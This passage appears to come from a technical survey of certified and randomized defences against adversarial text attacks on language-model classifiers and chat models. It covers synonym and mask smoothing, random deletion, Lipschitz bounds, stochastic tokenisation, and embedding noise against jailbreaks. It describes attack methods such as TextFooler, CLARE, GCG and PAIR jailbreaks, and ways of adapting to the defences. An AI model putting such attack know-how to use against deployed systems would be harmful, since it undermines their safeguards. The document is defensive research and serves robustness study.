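If the defender keeps 6 words of a 20-word review, H is 14/20 = 0.70 for one changed word and 14/20 · 13/19 = 0.48 for two. If the defender keeps only 2 words, H for two changed words rises to 18/20 · 17/19 = 0.81.

In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed word switches from the right label to a wrong one. The right label then loses a share of 1 − H, so it needs more than 0.5 + (1 − H) of the votes before the attack:

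| Words changed | H with 6 of 20 words kept | Share of votes needed | H with 2 of 20 words kept | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.90 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.48 | Impossible | 0.81 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.32 | Impossible | 0.72 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.13 | Impossible | 0.55 | 95% |

No certificate is possible when H is one half or less. Keeping fewer words avoids this, but the classifier then has to recognize a film review's tone from two words.

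### A tighter bound and its weakness

The calculation above is pessimistic, since it assumes that the classifier was right on every copy that showed the words in question. Zeng and colleagues therefore introduce β, the share of those copies on which it was right before the attack. Copies that were already wrong can't be lost, so the right label loses at most β(1 − H). If p is its share of the votes, the prediction is safe when

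p − β(1 − H) > 0.5

This bound is valid, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing the positions at random and found it was very close to p. They used p in its place, which simplifies the condition to p·H > 0.5. With 6 of 20 words kept and one word changed, a share of just over 71% is enough, instead of 80%.

But attackers don't choose positions at random. TextFooler starts with the words that affect the classifier most, and for those β can be much higher than p. Suppose one word in the 20-word review is decisive. The classifier is right on the 30% of copies that show the word and on another 45% that hide it, so p is 0.75. Under the simplified rule, 0.75 · 0.70 = 0.525, so the prediction is certified. But if the attacker replaces the decisive word and all the copies that show it flip, only 45% of the votes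 remain correct and the prediction changes. For that word β is 1, and the safe rule would have required 80% of the original votes to be correct.

The certificates that Zeng and colleagues report are therefore estimates for typical positions and don't hold against every attack. They tested the method on AG News, a collection of news items averaging 43 words, and on the short film reviews of SST2. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT:

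| Share of words masked | News: clean accuracy | News: median certificate | Reviews: clean accuracy | Reviews: median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word | 91.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words | 84.3% | 1 word |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 words | 83.3% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words | 81.4% | 2 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 words | – | – |

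These medians seem to be one word too high. When the defender masks 40% of the words, a single changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so even the simplified rule can't certify anything. The published procedure explains the discrepancy, because it raises the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments used the same procedure, the corrected best medians are four words for news and one for reviews.

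Masking, like random rewriting, works better on news items than on short reviews, whose label may depend on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text in which "love" is the only positive word. If the defender masks more than half of the words, "love" is hidden in most copies.

A certificate may not be desirable when changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. RanMASK allows any replacement, so a one-word certificate for "I love this film" would also guarantee the label "positive" for "I hate this film". SAFER avoids this as long as its table contains only real synonyms.

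### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the defenses directly. They combined the base classifier's outputs for 100 random copies in two ways, by counting votes and by averaging the raw scores. These are the accuracies of BERT classifiers on news items under TextFooler:

| Defense | Votes | Averaged raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
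| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |

With SAFER or light masking, nearly all copies get the same label, so the vote share hides the effect of TextFooler's small changes, while averaged raw scores reveal it. Extreme confidence hid the effect of small changes in a similar way in the experiments by Raina and colleagues. Masking 5% of the words can't certify even one changed word, so most of its 68.6% probably comes from poor feedback to the attacker. At 90% masking, the two figures are close, and more of the protection seems to be real.

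SAFER's 26.1% doesn't contradict its certificates, which apply to the vote, not to averaged scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend votes for systems in use because voting makes attacks harder. They recommend averaged scores for research on how robust a defense is.

### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

SAFER and RanMASK compare texts position by position, so they assume that the attacker keeps the length and order of the words. For Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues chose a separate kind of noise for each type of change:

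| Attack | Random change by the defender | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, close ones more often | The replacements' ranks by similarity, added up |
| Reordering | Shuffle the words within random groups | The number of places that words move, added up |
| Insertion | Shuffle the whole text and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings | The places moved, and the Euclidean distance between embeddings |
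| Deletion | Shuffle the whole text and blank out each word with a fixed probability | The places moved, and the number of deleted words |

For substitution, the closest synonym has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. If pA and pB are the vote shares of the two leading labels and s is the number of synonyms per word, one of the two formulas for the certified radius is

R = −(s/5)·ln(1 − pA + pB)

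With 250 synonyms and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is about 196. The attacker could then replace 48 words with their fourth-closest synonyms (48 × 4 = 192) without changing the prediction. Unlike the product of overlaps, this bound counts a close synonym as a smaller change than a distant one. But it treats the synonyms as points on a line, so that replacing "good" with "excellent" shifts the noise by one place. Real synonym lists don't shift this way, because "excellent" has its own neighbours. The guarantee is exact only if the defender's noise around the new word is a shifted copy of the noise around the old one.

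In the simpler case of shuffling, the defender puts all the words of a text in random order, so any reordering by the attacker has no effect on the distribution of the copies. The base classifier must then work without word order, which it can do for these tasks. With the whole text shuffled, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB reviews was 91.8%, about the same as the undefended classifier's clean accuracy of 91.5%. Shuffling would reduce accuracy more where the meaning depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man".

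Zhang and colleagues report these certified accuracies for BERT at their lowest noise level:

| Texts | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Text-CRS, reordering | Text-CRS, insertion | Text-CRS, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB reviews | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

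The figures are reported without a minimum radius, so they seem to count every correctly classified text with a certificate of any size. Accuracy falls as the required radius grows, eventually to zero. With more noise, it reaches zero at a larger radius, but fewer texts are certified. Zhang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that Text-CRS is more accurate than the older methods in all settings. At the highest noise level on IMDB, for example, Text-CRS certified 78.8% of reviews against substitution, while CISS, an older method, certified 84.0%.

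The certificates against insertion cover little. Zhang and colleagues measured distances between words in BERT's embedding space and found that a radius of 2 would cover about 53% of random insertions chosen from a word's five closest neighbours, and 11% of those chosen from its 50 closest. An attacker who inserts "not" or an unrelated sentence has no reason to choose close neighbours. The radius is easier to interpret for deletion, where a radius of 2 means that any two words can be deleted without changing the prediction.

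The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 64 percentage points over earlier certified defenses across five real attacks. Text-CRS averaged 81.7%. SAFER averaged 86.5% against TextFooler, but Zhang and colleagues count it as 0% on the four attacks that reorder, insert or delete words, which lowers its average to 17.3%. Against TextFooler alone, Text-CRS scored 88.0%, only 1.5 points more than SAFER. On the other four attacks, SAFER still classified between 66.8% and 80.0% of the altered texts correctly, although without a proof. The texts in this test had also already been altered in attacks on undefended classifiers. A certificate for such a text covers further changes to it, which is less relevant than a certificate for the original.

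### Random synonyms for large language models

Large language models can classify a text without special training, but they are expensive to run a thousand times per text, and many have never learned to read texts full of blanks. An earlier method, SelfDenoise, has the language model fill in the blanks before classifying the text, which adds to the cost. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace this step with a cheaper one:

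1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the defender keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The defender blanks out a random selection of these words and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and from embedding neighbours.
3. A program converts the resulting copies into embeddings, sorts them into clusters of similar meaning, and discards all but the largest cluster.
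4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.

The certificate uses RanMASK's formula with a factor γ in place of β. Wang and colleagues tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 on film reviews, news items and GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. They also gave the older methods the shortened texts from the first step. These are the average numbers of changed words that each method reportedly certified:

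| Method | Film reviews | News items | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clusters | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT made 1,000 random copies about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise. It also did better under actual attacks on Vicuna, an open language model. The TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of news items with CluCERT, compared with 34.4% with SelfDenoise and 47.1% with RanMASK. On film reviews, the figures were 41.3%, 44.6% and 52.3%.

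The certified numbers are much less reliable than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues set γ equal to the vote share, which has the same weakness as RanMASK's simplified rule. They also count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text. A single new word could alter the ranking and so affect whether several other words are selected.

CluCERT's proof also wrongly assumes that the copies of the original and attacked texts are identical when every changed word is replaced. This would be true if the words were replaced with blanks, which hide the attacker's word completely, but CluCERT uses synonyms, which depend on the word they replace. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the defender may use "considerate" in one copy and "courteous" in the other. SAFER handles this correctly by measuring how much the two words' synonym lists overlap.

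Discarding copies by cluster leaves another gap in the proof, because the share discarded can change when the text changes. Khilji and colleagues showed for images that a filter of this kind can make a certificate false. Wang and colleagues prove that their formula gives a larger radius if the clusters raise the leading label's share, but they don't prove that the formula still holds after copies are discarded. CluCERT's results under attack are some evidence of robustness, but its certified numbers lack the complete proof that supports SAFER's.

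### Changes outside the certificate

Even a correct certificate applies only to the synonym table or the number of substituted words it assumes. If SAFER's table contains "film" and "movie" but not "flick", the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who writes "flick" or "fi1m". The defender can enlarge the table, but larger groups of synonyms need longer lists, and the experiments with list sizes show that clean accuracy falls quickly as the lists grow.

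Random masking's guarantee covers both synonyms like "flick" and misspellings like "fi1m", but only when few words are changed. TextFooler altered about 17% of the words in short film reviews, or three to four words out of 20, while RanMASK's median certificate on such reviews covered at most two. On long reviews of 215 words, BERT-Attack changed about nine. To certify nine changed words, H, the chance that a random mask hides all of them, must be above one half. The defender could then leave at most 15 of the 215 words visible, even if every vote were correct. Attackers can also change more words than they need to fool an undefended classifier.

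*Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Newer work such as *S-GBT* (2026) still focuses on word substitution and leaves out some of the easiest changes to a text. Zeng and colleagues concede that masks give no guarantee against deletion, because the defender can't know which words are missing or how many. Certificates based on random deletion handle changes in length more directly.

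## Guarantees against insertions and deletions from random deletion

The guarantees from synonym lists and random masking hold only when an attack leaves the length of the text unchanged. Masking replaces words with blanks, so every masked copy of a 20-word review has 20 positions and every masked copy of a 21-word review has 21. The two reviews therefore have no masked copies in common. Inserting a single word, as published attacks such as CLARE can do, removes the overlap that the certificate depends on.

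A defender can restore the overlap by removing the hidden words and closing the gaps. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced this defense for computer files. For each copy, the defender deletes each element of the sequence independently with probability p and classifies what is left. If the deletions include the attacker's extra word, what is left of the altered text could also have come from the original.

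### Pairing the deletions

Suppose an attacker changes "a slow but touching film" into "a slow but rather moving film". This takes two edits, one insertion and one replacement. To compare the votes on the two texts, imagine that the defender draws their random copies in pairs:

1. Line up the texts along the words they share in the same order: "a", "slow", "but" and "film".
2. Make one random decision for each shared word and apply it to both texts.
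3. Make one decision for each replaced word and its replacement, so that "touching" and "moving" stay or go together.
4. Make a separate decision for each word that appears in only one text, here "rather".

Each text still loses each of its words independently with probability p, so the pairing doesn't affect either vote. The two copies are identical whenever all the edited words are deleted. This takes one deletion per edit, so with r edits it happens with probability p^r. No label's share of the vote can therefore differ between the two texts by more than 1 − p^r.

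With two labels, a prediction with vote share v is safe against r edits if v − (1 − p^r) > 0.5, which is equivalent to p^r > 1.5 − v. For p = 0.9 and v = 0.98, p^r must be above 0.52. Since 0.9^6 ≈ 0.531 and 0.9^7 ≈ 0.478, the certificate covers up to six edits.

The published formulas agree. *RS-Del* gives the radius as log(1.5 − v)/log p, which is 6.2 before rounding down. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the certificate to any number of labels. Its radius is log((2 + v₂ − v₁)/2)/log p, where v₁ and v₂ are the shares of the two leading labels. With v₂ = 0.02, the fraction is again 0.52.

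The proof for Gaussian noise finds the worst possible classifier. Huang and colleagues considered this intractable for random deletion, so they built their proof on the longest sequence that the two texts share. Their bound is pessimistic when symbols repeat, as bytes in a file do, because different deletions can then leave the same sequence. If every replacement is a word found nowhere else in either text, the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

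### Why the defender only needs to delete

The certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements, even though the defender only deletes. It requires only that similar texts often produce the same copies, and deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text. If the defender inserted random words instead, a copy of the original would match the altered text only if the defender happened to insert the attacker's word in the right place. Deletion also shortens the copies, so classifying them takes less computation.

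The certificate covers more changes if the attacker can only remove words. Suppose the attacker removes r words and the defender deletes each word with probability p. With probability p^r, the defender's deletions from the original text include those r words, and the resulting copies are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked text. If only 2% of the votes on the original text were wrong, at most 0.02/p^r of the votes on the attacked text can be wrong. For p = 0.9, this bound stays below one half for up to 30 removed words. The certificate covers fewer inserted words, because only copies that have lost all of them count toward the guarantee. With r insertions, at least 0.98·p^r of the votes are correct, which is a majority for up to six insertions at the same p.

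These numbers switch places when the defender certifies a text that may already have been attacked. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the defender must then reason backward, and undoing an insertion means deleting a word. If the received text has a vote of 98% to 2% and the attacker can only insert words, the certificate covers 30 insertions.

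### Long files can lose almost everything

Malware writers can add, remove or overwrite bytes in a program to get it past a scanner. Huang and colleagues protected MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes, and trained it on randomly shortened files. On one collection of Windows programs, the unprotected network was 98.9% accurate. These are the results with random deletion:

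| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Largest possible certificate | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 13 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 bytes | 688 bytes |

The third column gives the limit for a unanimous vote, where the formula only requires p^r to exceed one half. The medians almost reach this limit, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous for at least half of the files. The published ratios of certificate to file size imply that a typical file has about 250,000 bytes. After the defender deletes 99.5% of them, the network still receives about 1,250.

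At that rate, the network classified 91% of files correctly with a certificate for 128 edited bytes. Huang and colleagues argue that this is a useful distance, because 83% of the matches produced by a standard set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But 128 bytes is only about 0.05% of a typical file, and attackers can change much more. Four of the six published attacks they tried went well beyond the certified distance. The defended network resisted four of the six better than the unprotected one, but the proof doesn't cover changes that large.

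A defender can also lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. Huang and colleagues raised the median certificate for malicious files to 582 bytes this way, with no loss of accuracy. Their formula implies a threshold of about 5%. Harmless files then need 95% of the votes to pass, so they have almost no protection, but attackers rarely gain anything by making a harmless program look dangerous.

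### Short texts cannot

For text, Huang and colleagues deleted whole words and used RoBERTa as the base classifier. They classified 1,000 shortened copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to compute the certificate, with 95% confidence. LUN and SatNews are collections for detecting unreliable and satirical news. Each of the last three columns gives the clean accuracy and the median number of certified word edits at one deletion rate:

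| Texts | Average length | No defense | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| Spam emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| LUN | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
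| SatNews | 385 words | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

Accuracy on AG News collapses because the defender's deletions leave most copies of a text empty. At a 99% deletion rate, 68% of the copies of a 38-word text have no words left. The network gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote whatever the text's topic. With four equally common topics, the vote is right a quarter of the time.

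Certified distance and accuracy depend on more than length. The emails and film reviews are about equally long, but at 95% deletion the emails have more than three times the certified distance and much higher accuracy. The roughly 11 words left in each copy seem to be enough to recognize spam, whose signs are spread throughout the message, while a review's verdict may depend on a few words.

Random masking has nearly the same formula for replaced words, because a mask that hides 90% of the words covers r changed ones with a probability of about 0.9 to the power r. Random deletion can therefore cover insertions and deletions too without necessarily reducing the certified distance. In Huang's tests with 90% of words masked or deleted, both methods had a median certified distance of six edits on emails and LUN and two on film reviews. Masking did better on AG News, with a median of four edits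 compared with three for deletion. Blanks show the network where words are missing, which may help with short texts. Deletion was about three times faster because the network had fewer words to process.

Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their comparison because they calculated that its certificates for inserted and deleted words don't cover even one arbitrary edit in texts longer than two words.

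The results under actual attacks were mixed. With 90% of the words deleted, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for masking and 22.1% without a defense. Under CLARE, masking did better, with 77.3% against 67.9%, even though its guarantee excludes insertions. The time limit probably explains part of masking's lead. Attacks that took longer than ten minutes counted as failures, which favoured the slower defense. CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against random deletion and 4,253 against masking. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on either defense timed out, so those results can't be used to judge robustness.

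### A deletion rate that depends on length

A single deletion rate is a poor compromise for a collection with both short and long texts. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words n:

rate = max(0.9, 1 − k/n)

Here k is the average number of words to keep, which they set so that a text of average length has a deletion rate of 90%. For the spam emails, k is about 22. The defender deletes 90% of a 100-word email, 95% of a 440-word email and 99% of a 2,200-word email.

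This gives the attacker some influence over the noise, because adding words raises the deletion rate. Ignoring this could make the certificate false, as with the image filter that Khilji and colleagues examined. The two texts still have matching copies, but these are no longer equally likely. Suppose the original has n words and deletion rate p, the altered text has n′ words and rate p′, and deletion leaves exactly a particular set of m shared words. The probability of this is (1 − p)^m·p^(n−m) for the original and (1 − p′)^m·p′^(n′−m) for the altered text. For given lengths and rates, the ratio of these probabilities depends only on m.

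If the attacker has added words, p′ is higher than p, and copies that keep many words lose the most weight. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the correct votes came from those copies. It assigns the known vote share to the copies in order, starting with those that keep the most words, and calculates how much of that share remains at rate p′. If the attacker has removed words, the order reverses. A similar calculation bounds how much the runner-up can gain.

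Because the rate depends only on length, the defender only needs to check each way of dividing r edits into insertions, deletions and replacements, rather than every possible altered text. Six edits can be divided in 28 ways. Each check is a calculation based on the original vote and requires no further runs of the network. The attacker also has little influence on the rate. Adding six words to a 440-word email raises it from 95.00% to 95.07%.

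A second version, AdaptDel+, uses trials on the training texts to choose how many words to keep for each range of text lengths. The deletion rate can then jump when one extra word moves a text into the next range. The certificate remains valid because the check uses the correct rate for each possible length, but the certificate may be smaller for texts near a boundary.

Across four collections, the two versions increased the average certified distance by more than 50% over masking and fixed-rate deletion, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few extra certified edits can produce an increase of roughly this size. In the earlier email results, going from six certified edits to ten multiplied the number of covered texts by about 10 to the power 28. On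 Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the average certified distance was 0.75 words with a fixed rate, 0.99 with AdaptDel and 0.77 with AdaptDel+. Accuracy there was about 57%, compared with 69% for an undefended network.

### One run instead of thousands

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for certification by accepting a weaker guarantee. They classify one randomly shortened copy of the text and approve the prediction if the network's score is above a threshold, which they set beforehand by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabeled texts. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs get approval even though an attack has changed their label. The limit doesn't apply to any particular text or topic. On AG News, the method approved only 4.5% of texts at a distance of five insertions. Since that is less than 5%, the limit would hold even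 if every approval were wrong.

LipsLev, the non-random method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, limits how much one character edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the limit is G and the gap is g, the prediction is safe for g/G edits, rounded down. The networks they tested have three layers, and G is the product of one factor for each:

- **Embeddings.** Replacing a character changes the input by the distance between two embeddings, while inserting or deleting one changes it by the length of a single embedding. The factor is the largest of these values.
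- **Convolution.** The network reads the text in overlapping windows of 5 or 10 characters, so one character affects several windows. The factor adds up the largest possible effect at each position in the window.
- **Output.** The factor is the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

An insertion moves all later characters, but this does no harm because the network sums its results over the whole text regardless of position. During training, the developers divide each layer by its factor, which keeps G at or below 1. A gap of 2.7 then guarantees protection against at least two edits.

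This restriction greatly reduces accuracy. On the short film reviews of SST-2, the same kind of network scored about 67% with the restriction and about 87% without it, though the unrestricted network had no certificates. The bound also misses many texts that are safe. On AG News, trying every possible one-character edit showed that 62.1% of texts were classified correctly and remained so after any such edit, but LipsLev could prove this for fewer than two thirds of those texts. However, LipsLev took a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds.

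The table compares the methods on AG News. The figures for random deletion come from Zargarbashi and colleagues, who used *CERT-ED* as their full certificate:

| | Random deletion, full vote | Random deletion, one-copy certificate | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | Small convolutional network |
| Runs per text | About 2,000 | 1, plus about 50 for the label | 1 |
| Guarantee | For each text, with high confidence | On average over many texts | For each text, with certainty |
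| Edits covered | Any token edits | Token insertions | Any character edits |
| Correct, no edits | 91.0% | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| Correct and certified, 1 edit | 84.7% | 66.3% | 38.8% |
| Correct and certified, 2 edits | 75.2% | 43.6% | 13.9% |

*CERT-ED* certifies against word edits and LipsLev against character edits, but one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, as when an added space splits a word in two. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers any single character edit. The median *CERT-ED* certificate on AG News covers three word edits, so at least half of the texts are certified against any single character edit, a larger share than LipsLev certifies. Any number of typos within one word also count as a single word edit.

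*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded slopes, describes LipsLev as a first step for text. Extending LipsLev to BERT or RoBERTa would be difficult because both are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) explains that standard attention has no overall limit on how fast its output can change, so developers would have to alter the design. The tokenizer is another obstacle, because one typo can change how it splits a word, and LipsLev has no bound for that step. Random deletion avoids both problems by removing words before the tokenizer runs and treating everything after that as a single classifier.

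## Randomizing tokenization, embeddings and hidden layers

Random deletions, masks and synonyms can't change a text by less than one word. A defender can instead leave the words alone and randomize how the network represents them, through the tokenizer, the embeddings or the hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next). Embeddings and hidden states are continuous, like pixel values, so the defender can keep the noise small enough for an ordinary classifier to tolerate.

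### Cutting the same word into different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way, although its vocabulary allows many others. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with the word "revolution" and a small vocabulary containing all single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. The tokenizer would normally produce the single token "revolution", but this vocabulary allows nine segmentations, including "re-v-ol-ution" and ten separate letters. The network receives a different sequence of embeddings for each.

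Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pieces according to a learned list of rules. Developers can randomize the result in several ways:

- **BPE-dropout** skips some of the merges at random, which leaves words in smaller pieces.
- **StochasTok** starts from the normal tokens, picks one at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary, and repeats. It can't produce every segmentation. To reach "re-vol-ution", it would first have to create "revol" or "volution", and neither is a token.
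- **Uniform sampling** gives every segmentation with a chosen number of cuts the same probability.

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on word puzzles with four possible answers, such as which word ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 94.0% of them. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when they split the questions into tokens at random, without changing any letters.

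In the next experiment, an attacker chooses the segmentation. The attacker tries every segmentation that differs from the current one by two new tokens, for example by splitting one token in two, then keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer over the right one, and repeats until nothing improves. This reduced accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With uniform sampling during fine-tuning, accuracy under the same attack was 69.6%.

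Even a little randomness in training helped against random cuts. With one extra cut per ten tokens, the accuracy loss fell from 29.8 points to 11.7 with StochasTok and 4.8 with uniform sampling.

All this randomness occurs during training. At prediction time, the model uses the normal tokenizer, so an attacker has no random draws to average out and the model needs no extra computation. The method is therefore closer to adversarial training than to random resizing.

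The attack also requires control over the segmentation, which someone who types text into an ordinary service doesn't have, because the service runs its own tokenizer. If a service accepts tokens directly, its operator can prevent the attack by converting them back into text and tokenizing it again. Random segmentation in training might also help against misspellings, since a typo can change how a tokenizer splits a word, but the attacks in this study changed only the segmentation, so they didn't test this.

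Letter puzzles are also unusually sensitive to segmentation. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, given ten solved examples but no fine-tuning, lost 11.5 points on the puzzles when StochasTok made about three cuts per token. It lost only 1 to 5 points on six general question-answering datasets.

### Noise in the embeddings of a chat model

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add noise one step later, to the embeddings of a prompt. Their defense, RESTA, is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. It works as follows:

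1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add fresh noise to each.
2. Let the model choose the next token of its answer for each copy, and keep the most frequent choice.
3. Add that token to all the copies and repeat until the answer has 20 tokens.
4. Write the rest of the answer from the prompt without noise.

Protecting only the first 20 tokens saves computation, and an answer that begins with "Sorry, but I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Hase and colleagues also varied the direction of the noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise can move an embedding in any direction, while "hard directional" noise moves it only along the embedding's own direction, to try to preserve the meaning that direction may encode.

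They tested the defense on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with three kinds of jailbreak. GCG adds a string of tokens found with gradients, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and the third attack finds its additions by random search. For comparison, they ran the same token-by-token vote with random character edits instead of embedding noise. The quality score in brackets is the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers on ordinary prompts, adjusted for length:

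| Attack | Success without defense | With random character edits | With embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% (61.5) | 44% (47.5) | 9% (57.7) |
| PAIR | 84.1% (61.5) | 63.4% (46.1) | 50% (60.5) |
| Random search | 96% (61.5) | 73% (41.5) | 44% (59.2) |

Embedding noise did better on both measures, which supports the idea that small continuous changes do less damage than edits to the text. But the table uses a different noise setting for each attack, and a real system has to use one setting for all of them. A single stronger setting reduced GCG's success to 2% and PAIR's to 30.4%, with a quality score of 50.3. Noise also made the model worse at following precise instructions, such as a required word count. At the setting used against GCG in the table, the share of such prompts it answered correctly fell from 47% to 31.4%.

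All the jailbreak prompts came from a public collection, so none of the attackers had adapted to the noise. GCG already uses gradients, and an attacker could average them over many noisy copies, as in attacks on randomized image classifiers. GCG prompts are also easy to detect without adding noise. In the same paper, a perplexity filter detected all of them and rejected fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

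### Noise layers and masked words

RSMI puts the noise deeper in the network. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, fine-tune a classifier with Gaussian noise added after three or four of its layers. At prediction time, the noise stays on and the defender also hides suspicious words:

1. Run the text through the noisy network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, treating the predicted label as correct.
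2. Hide two to four of the words with the largest gradients. The answer depends heavily on these words, so an attacker has probably changed some of them.
3. Classify the result five times with fresh noise. If the vote is statistically clear, which with five votes means unanimous, return the label.
4. Otherwise, make 50 copies that hide different random selections of the high-gradient words, and return the majority label.

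The 50 copies can also be combined by averaging their raw scores. Moon and colleagues used averages for their main results because votes hide the attacker's progress, as in Zeng's tests of RanMASK. Under TextFooler, accuracy was as follows:

| Texts and network | No defense | RSMI without masks at prediction | RSMI, averaged scores | RSMI, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 5.9% | 34.9% | 56.4% | 77.2% |
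| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 0.5% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| News items, BERT | 16.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| News items, RoBERTa | 23.9% | 66.4% | 74.1% | 86.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about a point of the undefended networks or rose slightly. On news items, RSMI achieved most of its improvement even without masks at prediction time. This improvement can't be attributed to the noise alone, because that version was also trained on masked texts and on embeddings shifted along the gradient. Voting added another 8 to 22 points, probably largely because the attacker got poorer feedback.

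Another experiment supports this interpretation. Moon and colleagues removed the noise layers and hid two random words in each copy. Attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time when the defender used one copy and 96.3% when the defender averaged over 50. Since averaging made the defense less random and attacks more successful, they concluded that the random masks had worked mostly by obscuring the attacker's feedback. When the defender instead hid the two words with the largest gradients, which involved no randomness, attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time.

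Moon and colleagues also derive a certified radius for the noisy network, but they concede that nothing guarantees that a changed word stays inside it. The published formula is also wrong. It divides by one of the noise levels where the Gaussian certificate multiplies, so the radius would grow without limit as that noise approached zero. Only test results therefore support RSMI's robustness.

### AdvFooler and the ranking of words

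RSMI requires retraining and many runs per text. AdvFooler, introduced by Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), requires neither. It adds fresh Gaussian noise at every layer of an already trained classifier each time the classifier makes a prediction. The noise is meant to mislead query-based attacks, which rank words by how much the classifier's score falls when each one is removed or hidden. The defender raises the noise until clean accuracy has dropped by about one point.

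Their theorem describes what noise at one layer does to this ranking. Let h be the part of the network up to that layer and g the rest, so that g(h(x)) is the score for the true label. The defender adds a list v of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance ν. If the noise is small, g is nearly linear around h(x), and

g(h(x) + v) ≈ g(h(x)) + a·v

where a is the gradient of g at h(x). The last term is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean 0 and variance ν‖a‖².

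To measure a word's importance I, the attacker subtracts the score of the text without the word from the score of the full text. The second query has its own noise and its own gradient b. The measured importance is therefore normal with

mean I and variance ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The published theorem leaves out the squares, although the approximation in its proof leads to them.

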